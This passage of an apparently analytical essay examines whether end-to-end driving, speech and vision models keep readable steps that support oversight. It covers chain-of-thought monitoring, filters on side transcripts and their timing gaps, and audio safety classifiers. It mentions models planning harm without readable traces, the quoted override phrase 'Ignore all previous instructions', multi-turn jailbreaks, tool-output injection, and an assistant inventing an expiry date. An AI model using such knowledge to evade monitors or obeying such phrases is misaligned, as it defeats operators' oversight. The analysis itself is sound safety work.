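- **Hidden planning:** How much serious harm could a model plan and carry out without writing down anything incriminating? Readable reasoning is worth much less if the answer is "most of it".
- **Rate of decline:** How quickly are chains of thought becoming less informative in leading models, and can training reverse this without teaching models to write reassuring text?
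- **Replacements:** Will tools that read internal states, or some other method, work reliably before written reasoning stops being useful?
- **Crowding out:** Does relying on readable reasoning draw effort away from other safeguards, as Achiam fears, or do developers pursue both?
- **Missing information:** How often do tone, background sound or unlisted features of a road scene change the right decision, and do end-to-end systems actually use them when they do?
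- **Overall safety:** With comparable data, sensors and roads, do end-to-end cars crash less often than modular ones, and does less error passing between stages explain the difference?

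## The view that jointly trained systems can keep readable steps

Many engineers who build driving and speech systems think joint training and readable steps are compatible, although in both views so far they are alternatives. A developer can train a network as a whole and still train part of it to produce a list of objects, a named concept or a sentence of explanation.

People would then have something to read, but its value for oversight depends on how the system uses it. A readable output is required if the system can compute its action only from that output, like the transcript in a cascade. It is parallel if the network produces it alongside the action, using the same internal numbers for both. Suppose a voice model writes "refund $15" as it prepares to call the shop's refund tool. Changing the text to "$50" changes the refund if the output is required. If it is parallel, the model could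 write "$15" and still send $50. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in words, warns that such text "may explain the action after the fact rather than determine it".

A parallel output can still be accurate most of the time. But a mistake in it doesn't affect the action, so training the system on its actions alone won't correct the mistake. Many designs are in between, with the action depending on both the readable output and unreadable numbers that bypass it. A diagram of how the components connect can't show how much each of these affects the action.

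### Driving modules trained together

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, the best-known early example of the idea in driving. UniAD has separate modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting how other road users will move and forecasting which patches of ground they will occupy, and engineers can display the result of each one. The modules pass each other lists of numbers called queries, each of which might stand for one tracked car. Training adjusts all of the modules to reduce the error in the final plan, which answers the complaint about training detectors separately.

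The planner works from the queries, though, and an extra output layer turns the same queries into the boxes on an engineer's screen. Deleting the cyclist's box would not change the proposed path. Most of UniAD's readable outputs are parallel to the planner in this way, but the occupancy forecast is an exception. Once the network has proposed a path, UniAD shifts it away from any ground that the forecast marks as occupied, so changing the forecast can change where the car goes.

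Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes a similar compromise at General Motors, where he directs onboard autonomy. Shared encoders turn the sensor data into embeddings, which are again lists of numbers. Decoders turn the embeddings into maps and tracks (records of where each object has been), which people can read. The part that generates the car's trajectory receives the embeddings as well as the maps and tracks. Guardrails then check the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. In training, General Motors can also use the maps and tracks to penalise trajectories that hit something or cross a boundary.

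Agarwal counts the direct route for embeddings as an advantage because information that the decoders miss can still reach the trajectory generator. The car may slow down for a school bus that no decoder reports, but it may also ignore a cyclist who was reported. An engineer who finds the cyclist in the log can tell that the decoder detected them, but not whether the generator used that information.

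The readable outputs have more influence over the guardrails, which can also use them. A guardrail that relies on the tracks will reject a path through a listed cyclist but may accept a path through an unlisted one. The outputs therefore provide a real check on which paths are rejected, though not on which paths are proposed. Agarwal argues that a purely end-to-end model is still difficult to interpret and validate with guardrails around it, which is why General Motors adds the decoders. He claims that they make faults easier to attribute, but he gives no measurements of how much the generator relies on them.

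### Alpamayo's written reasoning

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a plain-language explanation before they produce a trajectory. NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026), a marketing page for carmakers, says these explanations let engineers "audit exactly why an AI made a specific driving decision". Engineers could do this only if the trajectory depended on the explanation.

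*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first of these models, describes a design with two parts. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion. It then writes what NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, a sentence or two that gives a driving decision and the reasons for it, such as moving right within the lane because of construction barriers. A second network, the action expert, refines random noise in several steps into about six seconds of acceleration and steering. To do this, it uses the internal numbers the first model has stored for the images, the motion history and the written reasoning. The reasoning comes before the trajectory and can influence it, but the images and motion history also reach the action expert directly.

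Explanations in earlier datasets were often too vague to check, such as advice to be cautious, or cited events that happened only after the decision. To avoid these problems in its training text, NVIDIA had annotators first watch the two seconds before a decision and list the possible causes. They then watched the next six seconds and chose the decision from a fixed list, which includes yielding and changing lanes. Each explanation names a particular manoeuvre, so a program can compare the explanation with the manoeuvre.

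The comparison works by rules. A program converts the predicted trajectory into simple motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and checks whether they match. An explanation scores 1 if it matches the trajectory in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. It also scores 0 if the program can't recognise a decision in it. NVIDIA trained a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters, in four ways:

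| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Agreement with trajectory | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus a reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus a reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, the explanations improved but matched the car's behaviour less often. Someone judging the model by its explanations would have thought it was getting better. Adding a reward for agreement between the explanations and the behaviour fixed much of this problem and also brought the trajectories closer to those of human drivers. In the final version, about one explanation in six still either failed to match the trajectory or was impossible to parse.

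Agreement between the explanation and the path is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the path depends on the explanation. A passenger who describes the road accurately will usually agree with the driver without affecting the steering. Training can also raise the agreement score by adjusting either the explanation or the path to fit the other.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether the trajectories of Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in the series, depend on its explanations. For the same scene, the experimenters supplied explanations that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either the camera images or the motion history. Removing the explanation and keeping the other inputs also made little difference. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 in any configuration, and it had a small influence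 on a second model, OpenREAD, only when the experimenters removed the images. The study calls the reasoning "functionally decorative" as far as the car's actions are concerned. Although NVIDIA placed the text before the trajectory, the text behaved like a parallel output in this test.

Both this result and NVIDIA's finding that reasoning improves driving can be right, although they seem to conflict. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for a version that NVIDIA had trained to produce only trajectories. Learning to write explanations may have taught the network to pick out what matters in a scene, and it could then use that ability without relying on the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) criticizes an earlier study on related grounds, because comparing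 models trained with and without reasoning cannot show whether a particular model's trajectory depends on what it has written. The paper proposes editing the generated reasoning, and also removing an important object from the camera image to see whether the reasoning and the trajectory change together.

The evidence from pruning Alpamayo 1.5 is less clear-cut. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) estimated how much removing each part of the vision-language model would harm the reasoning and, separately, the trajectory. The two resulting rankings of parts largely agreed in the earlier layers and diverged in the later ones. With 24% of the whole model's parameters removed, models pruned with the best rival methods drove about as well as the one pruned with their method, but lost far more of their ability to answer questions about driving scenes. That suggests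 the two abilities are partly separate. At 30%, only their method preserved the reasoning, and the model pruned with it also drove much better than the others. This might mean that the trajectory does need the reasoning, or only that careless pruning at that level damages everything.

A further difficulty is that, in the architecture Kim and colleagues describe, the action expert takes as input the internal numbers stored at each word's position, not the words themselves. These numbers can hold information about the scene that the word doesn't express. A trajectory could therefore depend on them without following what the sentence says.

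NVIDIA could make the action expert depend on the reasoning by removing its other inputs, but a car that steered from text alone would probably drive badly, because a sentence can't give the exact position of a kerb.

### CW-Net's required concepts

A narrower approach leaves the detailed geometry alone and requires a readable output only when the system chooses between possible paths. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, did this with a planner from the self-driving company Motional. The study was a collaboration between Motional and MIT, published in *Nature*.

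The planner receives a list of objects from a separate perception module and considers 146 candidate trajectories. It represents each candidate, together with the scene, as a list of numbers. A final layer scores the candidates by how closely they resemble human driving, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. Kenny and colleagues replaced this layer with two parts and called the result the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The first part estimates the probability of each of eight or ten concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second scores the candidate using only those estimates.

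The researchers trained the first part on labelled scenes and the second to pick the same trajectories as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, CW-Net's driving differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure.

The system must output the concepts, but it isn't end-to-end in the usual sense, because it has a separate perception module and the researchers added the concepts to a finished planner. They expect the method to transfer to end-to-end networks and to models like Alpamayo, but they did not test this in the study.

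#### On the test track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a Motional car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and the concept probabilities on the dashboard. They recorded what the driver thought was happening, both before and after the driver looked at the concepts. Three surprises occurred, none of them staged.

In one case, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the probability of the explanation "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The planner had treated the empty road as if it contained a stopped vehicle. The explanation was wrong about the road, but it correctly described what the planner was doing, which is what an engineer needs to know to find the fault.

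In another case, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist while the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this over several runs and began to engage self-driving mode from lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency system had braked each time. The perception module had detected the cyclist, and the dashboard map displayed its detections. But Motional had not configured the planner to take cyclists as input, so the detection did not affect its choices. Even in a modular system, then, an item on the object list can play no part in the decision, and here the list was falsely reassuring.

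The case also shows a limit to what a required output can guarantee. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a company post, Tomov (2026), one of the study's senior authors, writes, "If the car brakes, it’s because a given concept triggered it". This is true of the planner's choice of trajectory but not of the whole car, which braked for the cyclist because of a system that CW-Net does not cover.

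In the third surprise, a car stopped just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the display showed a high probability of "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car set off again. For this test, the researchers used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier runs beside the original scoring layer without affecting it. The explanation was useful, but the driver had to move the car to check it.

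#### What changed in people's predictions

The researchers then showed recordings of the three surprises to nine Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public. Each person chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, for example if the cone were gone. They then watched again with the concepts displayed and answered the same questions. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 members of the public moved towards the correct reason, by changing their answer or adjusting their confidence. People whose understanding improved also tended to predict the car's behaviour better. Everyone saw the explanations on the second viewing, so some or all of the improvement may have come from watching and thinking again.

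A larger study had a comparison group. Kenny and colleagues drove on public roads in Las Vegas, with a person at the controls and CW-Net running in the background, and selected 12 clips, of which six resembled the surprises on the track and six were ordinary. Of the 99 participants in the analysis, 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip, the screen went blank and participants answered questions about what the car had detected, why it behaved as it did, and what it would do in a different situation.

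In the surprising clips, the group that saw concepts did better on all three. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations for predictions, usually considered a medium effect, and 1.0 or more for the other two. In the ordinary clips, the groups did not differ significantly, though the group with concepts scored about half a standard deviation lower on why the car behaved as it did. With so few participants, the study can't rule out that the display confuses people when nothing is wrong.

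These results are about people's understanding, and nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports the project website's caution that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and may not have that time in an emergency.

#### Whether the labels mean what they say

CW-Net's concepts often misdescribed the road. When the network reported that a concept applied, it was right only 23% of the time on average, and its performance on cyclists was close to zero. Kenny and colleagues answer that these errors reveal what the planner has not learned to tell apart, such as a red light and a green one. This is a good answer for the required version, where a concept missing from the display is also missing from the scoring. In the parallel version, a low reading could just mean that the classifier is poor.

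It is still surprising that a planner can drive almost exactly as before when its final stage receives only a few values, many of them inaccurate. One possible explanation is information leakage, in which a network uses its named concepts to carry information that the names don't describe. De Santis, a researcher on a different project, told MIT News that "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". A small difference between two probabilities could help CW-Net rank two trajectories for reasons unrelated to cyclists or stopped cars. Researchers could check for this by rounding every probability to yes or no and seeing whether the car still drives as well. If it drove worse, the planner would still need the concepts, but a person reading their names would miss part of the information it was using.

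### Speech models that write as they talk

Speech developers have adopted a similar idea because models tend to make more sense when they produce text along with sound. *Moshi* (2024), by Défossez and colleagues at the French laboratory Kyutai, introduced an influential version in a model that can listen and talk at the same time. Moshi divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. In each frame, it predicts a piece of text for its own speech, or a blank if no new word is due, and then predicts the sound. Adding this text, which Kyutai calls an "inner monologue", roughly tripled the share of spoken general-knowledge questions that the model answered correctly, compared with a version that produced only audio.

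Moshi produces the text first and uses it as an input to the sound. Kyutai also found that the same design could be turned into a speech synthesiser, which reads out whatever words it receives, by training it with the text running further ahead of the audio. But in ordinary conversation the audio also draws on the internal state that produced the text, so Moshi could in principle say something slightly different from what it writes. The audio also carries information that the text lacks, such as whether an "of course" is warm or sarcastic. A filter would also have very little time to stop a word unless the developer delayed the audio.

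Alibaba strengthened this dependence in its Qwen models, which have a "Thinker" that takes in sound, images and text and writes the reply, and a "Talker" that speaks it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, from early 2025, the Talker received both the text of the reply and the Thinker's internal representation of it. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba stopped giving the Talker this representation in the next version because it added almost nothing to the text. The Talker still receives features of the incoming sound and video so that it can, for example, match a speaker's tone. Alibaba points out that other software, including a safety filter, can now change the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it. That gives an end-to-end speech model a checkpoint much like the one before the synthesiser in a cascade.

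Neither Moshi nor Qwen3-Omni has to transcribe what the user says. If either model mishears a refund amount, its text and speech will both give the wrong figure, and a filter could detect the mistake only with a transcript from a separate program.

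## Whether a separate transcript or caption can replace the missing step

An operator of a speech-to-speech model can run a speech recogniser beside it, transcribe both sides of the call and filter the text. The voice model never reads this transcript, whereas the language model in a cascade works from the transcript it is given. The recogniser and the voice model may therefore interpret the same speech differently, and the filter may flag speech too late to block it.

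### What a side transcript restores

A separate transcript restores logs and audits almost completely. The shop can search a month of calls for promises its assistant shouldn't have made, or compare each refund with what the customer asked for. A misheard word rarely affects a search for patterns, though it can decide a dispute about a single call. Operators can also reuse rules they wrote for text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to its newest voice models as to its text models, which lets it measure how common different kinds of abuse are.

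A filter that reads a side transcript can also stop actions such as refunds, because a refund can wait half a second without the customer noticing. OpenAI's developer guide *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends running any action that needs approval only after its checks have passed, and keeping it blocked if a check fails or times out. This restores the operator's checkpoint for the refund, provided the transcript is accurate.

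### When the two programs hear different words

OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident" while the voice model correctly replied about an auto accident. Anyone reading that log would guess the right word. A wrong number is harder to spot, like the confusion of "fifteen" and "fifty" in the earlier refund example, and someone has to listen to the recording to find out which program misheard.

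OpenAI suggests having the voice model transcribe the caller's speech. After each utterance, the application sends the model a separate request to write down the caller's words, and keeps the result out of the conversation. The model can use what it heard earlier in the call, such as the spelling of a name. In OpenAI's examples, this cost 3 to 5 times as much as the separate recogniser when the model received only the latest utterance, and 16 to 22 times as much when it received the whole session.

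This should make mismatches rarer, but the model can still reply without the transcript. It processes the audio twice under different instructions, once to reply and once to transcribe, and the two results can disagree. For a refund, it may be safer to have the assistant read the amount back and wait for a yes. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* likewise advises clarifying important dates, names and numbers when the caller's intent is uncertain.

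Transcripts of the assistant's own speech can be wrong too. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a June 2026 session in which the assistant was listing protection plans when it suddenly offered to cancel a subscription and invented an expiry date. The participant heard this, but the logged transcript stopped at the word "I", just before the assistant went wrong, so a filter reading the transcript would have missed the error. The user saw the problem two or three times in about two weeks of testing. This is one person's account of one set-up, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

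When a caller interrupts, a carelessly kept log will also include sentences nobody heard, because text keeps arriving for speech the application has already cut off. A developer describes this in *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation*. When an application tells the server to cut off the audio, OpenAI deletes the server's transcript of it. An operator who needs to know what the caller heard should therefore record the audio as it plays and transcribe the recording afterwards.

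### When the verdict arrives after the words

Filters for text chat have largely solved the timing problem. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks a language model's reply sentence by sentence, taking 36 milliseconds per check on average. A typical reply in the paper has 160 tokens in 16 pieces. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, the model would write each piece in 0.2 seconds and the whole reply in 3.2 seconds. Stopping for every check would add about 0.58 seconds (16 × 0.036). If the model keeps writing while the filter checks the previous piece, only the last check adds a delay, of 0.036 seconds.

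*Predict, Don't React* (2026) states that a filter checking every token must reach its verdict in less time than the model needs to produce the next token. In speech, the filter has until the caller hears the words, which can be well after the model produces them. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) points out that hardware can generate speech much faster than a loudspeaker plays it. On one graphics card, for example, the speech synthesiser in *TontaubeV1* (2026) runs about 12.5 times faster than playback. A filter can use the extra time. A model that listens while it talks probably leaves less of it, because the model can't prepare speech far ahead when the caller may interrupt at any moment.

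The following numbers are all illustrative. The assistant says a forbidden phrase that lasts one second, and the recogniser and filter together need 0.7 seconds after the phrase is complete. Time starts when the model begins producing sound, which is also when the caller begins to hear it if there is no buffer. The buffer needed to keep the whole phrase from the caller is then:

buffer = (end of phrase ÷ generation speed) + checking time − start of phrase

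The start and end are positions in the spoken reply, in seconds, and the speed is a multiple of playback speed. If the result is negative, no buffer is needed.

| Illustrative case | Caller hears phrase, without a buffer | Verdict arrives | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech generated 5 times faster than playback, phrase 2 seconds in | 2.0–3.0 s | 1.3 s | None |
| Same speed, phrase opens the reply | 0.0–1.0 s | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
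| Speech generated at playback speed, phrase 2 seconds in | 2.0–3.0 s | 3.7 s | 1.7 s |
| Same, but checking takes 1.4 seconds | 2.0–3.0 s | 4.4 s | 2.4 s |

When speech is generated faster than it is played, the filter can catch a phrase in the middle of a reply before the caller hears it. This doesn't work at the start of a reply, because generation has not yet got ahead of playback. In the third case, the caller has heard the entire phrase 0.7 seconds before the filter finishes checking it. Cutting the call off at that point is too late to block the phrase, though it may prevent a second bad sentence.

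The table also assumes that the filter checks each phrase as soon as it is complete. But OpenAI's older voice software checks every 100 characters by default, which is six or seven seconds of speech at an ordinary pace. Even if the transcript arrives five times faster than speech, collecting 100 characters takes more than a second. Some rules can only be applied to a complete answer, such as a rule that any mention of a refund must include its conditions. If an eight-second answer is generated at playback speed, checking all of it before playing it would mean 8.7 seconds of silence.

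### Moderation in OpenAI's voice products

According to OpenAI's documents, its GPT-Live models in ChatGPT check both the caller's speech and their own during the conversation. When a check finds something potentially unsafe, OpenAI's system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Most of these measures limit harm after a conversation has started to go wrong. The system card doesn't report how often a check finishes before the caller hears the words.

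Developers who build on GPT-Live have to arrange their own checks. For most applications, OpenAI recommends reading the transcripts while the conversation continues, blocking any affected action, and sending the model a corrective instruction, such as to stop speaking and refuse. OpenAI warns that this instruction can't take back anything the caller has already heard.

A developer who needs every sentence checked before the customer hears it must hold back the audio in the software that plays it. The application collects a stretch of speech and its transcript, runs the check, and plays the original audio only if the speech passes. If the check fails or times out, or no transcript arrives, the application discards the audio and uses a safe fallback. This is a real checkpoint, but it takes work to build. GPT-Live doesn't mark where one stretch of speech ends, so the developer has to detect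 the pauses, and a pause may come halfway through an answer. Discarded speech also stays in the model's memory of the conversation, so the assistant may carry on as though the customer had heard it.

OpenAI's move from its Realtime models to GPT-Live also removed a checkpoint, although both are end-to-end. With a Realtime model, a developer can turn off automatic replies and check the caller's words before asking for an answer. GPT-Live, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*), decides when to speak. According to LiveKit, which makes software for voice applications, an application can't create or cancel a GPT-Live reply. The application can stop playing the sound, but the model keeps talking until it stops on its own. An operator can therefore still block what the caller hears, but can no longer make the model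 wait while the caller's words are checked.

### Checking the sound as well as the words

Even a perfect, instant transcript would capture only the words of a call. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) addresses this by splitting the check in two. One part, SoundGuard, scores the audio itself for things like a child's voice, the voice of a particular public figure, gunfire or a scream. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, and scores the text for 15 kinds of risk, including fraud, harassment and sexual content.

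Rules then combine the scores. A rule lists some sounds, some kinds of content, or both, and applies only if every score on its list reaches a threshold. For example, an operator could block sexual content in a child's voice, or misinformation in a politician's voice. The operator can read which scores triggered a block, and can change a rule without retraining either detector. But accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. On the researchers' own tests, it averaged 87% with every threshold at 0.5, but only 36% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.9.

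Those tests come from AudioSafetyBench, which Kang and colleagues built from the published policies of more than 20 audio platforms, such as Spotify, Zoom and Discord. It has 13,535 English clips, plus translations into 16 other languages. The clips include cloned celebrity voices, children's voices and harmful sounds without speech. About half of the clips that test spoken content are harmless but easy to mistake for harmful, such as news reports or safety training. On the English speech clips, the researchers compared AudioGuard with general models that take in audio and had instructions to act as safety judges:

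| System | Words judged correctly | Voice judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% |

Gemini 3 judged the words as well as AudioGuard did. Nearly all of AudioGuard's advantage over it came from recognising who was speaking. Across all seven test sets, including three by other researchers, AudioGuard averaged 87.1%, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 and 67.2% for GPT-Audio.

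The voice comparison isn't quite fair to the general models. Kang and colleagues trained SoundGuard on recordings of more than 6,000 public figures, and asked the other models to name the speaker from the sound alone. A commercial model may decline to do that for privacy reasons, which would count as an error here. Also, on one set of clips, AudioGuard scored 89.0% when both the sound and the words had to be right but only 79.0% on the sound alone, which is impossible if both scores cover the same clips. I would trust the broad pattern more than the exact figures.

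The benchmark also can't measure how often transcript filters fail in ordinary use, because Kang and colleagues kept an unsafe clip only if a standard transcript filter had missed it.

Kang and colleagues tested a way to make text filters more accurate on side transcripts. A filter trained on clean text may misjudge transcripts that contain speech-recognition errors, so they converted their training text to synthetic speech and back, then trained the filter on the imperfect result. Its accuracy on spoken content rose from 91.7% to 94.8%, cutting its errors by more than a third. Any operator with a text filter could copy the method cheaply. But synthetic speech is clearer than most phone calls, and a filter trained this way may still perform poorly on calls with bad sound. When the researchers mixed background noise into the speech clips, AudioGuard's combined accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%.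 Language made a larger difference. The filter, trained only on English, scored 0.86 in English and 0.56 in Hindi on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms.

AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip, compared with 2.5 for GPT-Audio and 3.2 for Gemini 3, although their times include sending the audio over the internet. AudioGuard is fast enough to screen a recording before someone clones the voice in it, but in a live call it is the slow check described in the last row of the timing table.

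#### VoiceSHIELD's faster check

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) saves time by not waiting for the transcript. A recogniser like Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into internal numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into words one after another. VoiceSHIELD averages the encoder's numbers over the whole clip, and a small classifier uses the result to estimate the probability that the speaker is trying to attack the system. The decoder can write the transcript at the same time. The classifier takes 45 to 60 milliseconds on a fast graphics card and 90 to 120 on a mid-range one. Producing the transcript as well takes 180 to 350 milliseconds.

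These times are measured from the end of the clip. If a caller talks for eight seconds, the average length in the data, the verdict comes about a tenth of a second after they finish. That is soon enough for a turn-taking system to hold back a reply, but not to judge a sentence while the caller is still saying it.

Ranjan and colleagues, who work at the voice company Emvo, tested VoiceSHIELD on 947 clips, of which 300 were malicious. It missed 7 of the malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of the 647 safe ones. The test was fairly easy, because voice actors recorded the clips in English in a studio, and the safe examples are requests like setting a timer, while the malicious ones include "Ignore all previous instructions". A transcript filter would probably separate most of those too, so the high score doesn't show that analysing the sound added much. Four of the seven missed clips had noticeable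 background noise, so VoiceSHIELD may do worse on phone lines. Ranjan and colleagues recommend using it as one of several layers of defence.

Another drawback of averaging over the clip is that it plays down brief sounds, such as a gunshot or one hidden command in a long, harmless request. Ranjan and colleagues consider this an advantage because malicious intent usually runs through a whole utterance. VoiceSHIELD's verdict is also harder to audit than AudioGuard's. An operator gets a probability and a transcript, but the probability isn't based on the transcript, so the transcript may not explain why VoiceSHIELD blocked a call.

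### Turning images into captions

Models that take in images have a similar problem, since safety training on text may not carry over to pictures. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early, simple defence. The model first answers with the image in view, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If so, it captions the image with the user's question in mind and answers again from only the caption and the question. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, the method improved safety by 37.6% on one benchmark and 71.3% on another, without new training.

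The model must rely on the caption for its second answer because it no longer has the picture, so a filter that edits the caption changes what the model can use. A transcript running beside a voice model is not a required step in this way. The captioning method, however, depends on the model detecting that its first answer was harmful. If it doesn't, the first answer stands and there is no caption to filter.

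The gains were also large partly because the harm in both benchmarks was easy to put into words. In one, the pictures are mostly ordinary and the harmful request is in the question, while in the other, much of the harm is typed into the image. A caption is less useful when the danger depends on a detail it omits, such as the dose printed on a medicine bottle or a street sign that reveals where someone lives. Writing the caption with the question in mind helps, but the captioner still has to recognise which details matter. The model that answers the question also writes the caption, so an image that misleads the model may make the caption wrong as well.

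A current product, GPT-Live, uses much the same arrangement, though OpenAI doesn't present it as a safety measure. OpenAI advises developers to send images to a separate vision model and pass the relevant text back to the voice model. This gives an operator text to check before GPT-Live can talk about the image, but the voice model can't mention anything the text leaves out, including a hazard the user needed to hear about.

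### Harms in the words and harms in the sound or image

Some harms are in the words themselves, such as threats, instructions for a crime, leaked card numbers and promises that the shop can't keep. For these, a side transcript is a good substitute for the missing step in logs and in decisions about actions. It is a fair substitute for speech if the operator accepts a delay. The main risk is a transcription error in a short, important detail, and reading the detail back to the caller reduces that risk.

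A transcript also misses harms that involve no words, such as a scream or a gunshot, as well as the beep that tells an automated caller to start leaving a message. To catch the beep, OpenAI suggests sending a copy of the call's audio to a separate detector. With images, a transcript would miss a recognisable face or a violent scene. He, Qi and colleagues add in *Cascaded to End-to-End* that some major benchmarks reward audio models for identifying a speaker's gender, age and emotion. If an assistant treated callers differently because of their accent, each transcript might look normal, and someone would find the pattern only by comparing many calls with the recordings.

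Some harms depend on the combination of words and voice. A politician's voice is harmless on a news programme, and a false claim about an election may be an obvious joke in a comedian's own voice, but the same claim in a clone of the politician's voice is a serious deception. To catch it, an operator needs the transcript, a detector that works on the sound, and a rule that combines their results.

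A sound detector restores part of what the transcript leaves out, but like the object lists in driving systems, it can report only what it has labels for. AudioGuard, for example, has a label for a scream but none for a voice in the background coaching the caller.

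## Whether end-to-end designs are easier to attack

A speech-to-speech model receives everything in a recording, including background voices that a transcript might leave out. This widens its attack surface, the set of inputs and connections through which someone can make a system misbehave. *Cascaded to End-to-End* (He et al., 2024) argues that a transcript limits the damage hostile audio can do. In a cascade, a doctored recording can at most make the recogniser write the wrong words, which is no worse than the attacker typing them. In an end-to-end model, the answer is computed directly from the sound, so an attacker who controls the sound has more direct influence over the model's behaviour.

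He and colleagues did not test this and based it partly on earlier attacks on models that take images as input. Wrong words can also do a lot of harm, since a doctored recording could turn a $15 refund into a $50 one. But in a cascade, the amount appears in the transcript, where a rule can check it against the price of the order before the refund is paid.

The same paper questions whether every product needs direct audio, since a cascade may be enough for an assistant that only carries out spoken commands. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a case for least privilege, the security rule that each part of a system should receive only the information its job requires. The researchers collected clips of 12 public figures and removed any in which GPT-4o could name the speaker from the transcript alone. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify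 speakers, but when it did attempt this on the remaining clips, its accuracy ranged from 11.5% for the poet Ocean Vuong to 100% for Donald Trump. The test covered only well-known people, but someone could misuse the same ability to identify an anonymous caller.

In another test, 43 synthetic voices spoke the same sentence about being a great construction worker. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. With so few voices, chance may explain part of the gap, and some variations of the test showed little or no bias. A language model given only the transcript could not have told the speakers apart.

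### Weak points in a cascade

Hostile instructions can pass from one stage of a cascade to the next, as errors do. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) that recognition errors can dominate what a speech system does afterwards.

These errors may also affect some callers more than others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *VoxSafeBench*, a safety benchmark for speech models, and discarded any synthetic clip in which the recogniser Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the various Chinese accents. The speech synthesiser may have caused some of the errors. But if real calls follow the same pattern, a cascade and its filters will act on the wrong words more often for callers with certain accents.

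A transcript can also hide who was speaking. If the recogniser picks up a television or a bystander, a simple transcript may mix their words with the caller's, and the language model may treat the extra words as part of the request.

Hostile text can also enter later, when an assistant calls a tool and reads the result. Wang and colleagues found that models refused much less often when an unsafe instruction came from a tool's output than when it came from the user. The models they tested process speech directly, so switching to an end-to-end voice agent doesn't remove this weakness.

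### The same request in text and in speech

VoxSafeBench has 22 tasks in English and Chinese, with 26,372 test items covering safety, fairness and privacy. In some tasks the risk is in the words, and the model receives the same request as text, clean speech, and speech with varied accents, emotions and background noise. In others the words are harmless and the risk comes from the sound, as when the speaker asking how to use a power drill has a child's voice. Wang and colleagues tested three open models (Qwen3-Omni, Mimo-Audio and Kimi-Audio) and three closed ones (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o-Audio), plus reasoning versions of Qwen3-Omni and Mimo-Audio.

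When the words were openly harmful, moving from text to speech did not substantially reduce safety. Every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of the time for English text and 92.1% for clean speech. Attempts to wear down the models' refusals worked in both text and speech, but they worked better in text, where attacks over several turns left most models refusing less than 15% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that models give longer, more detailed answers in text and more often give a short refusal in speech.

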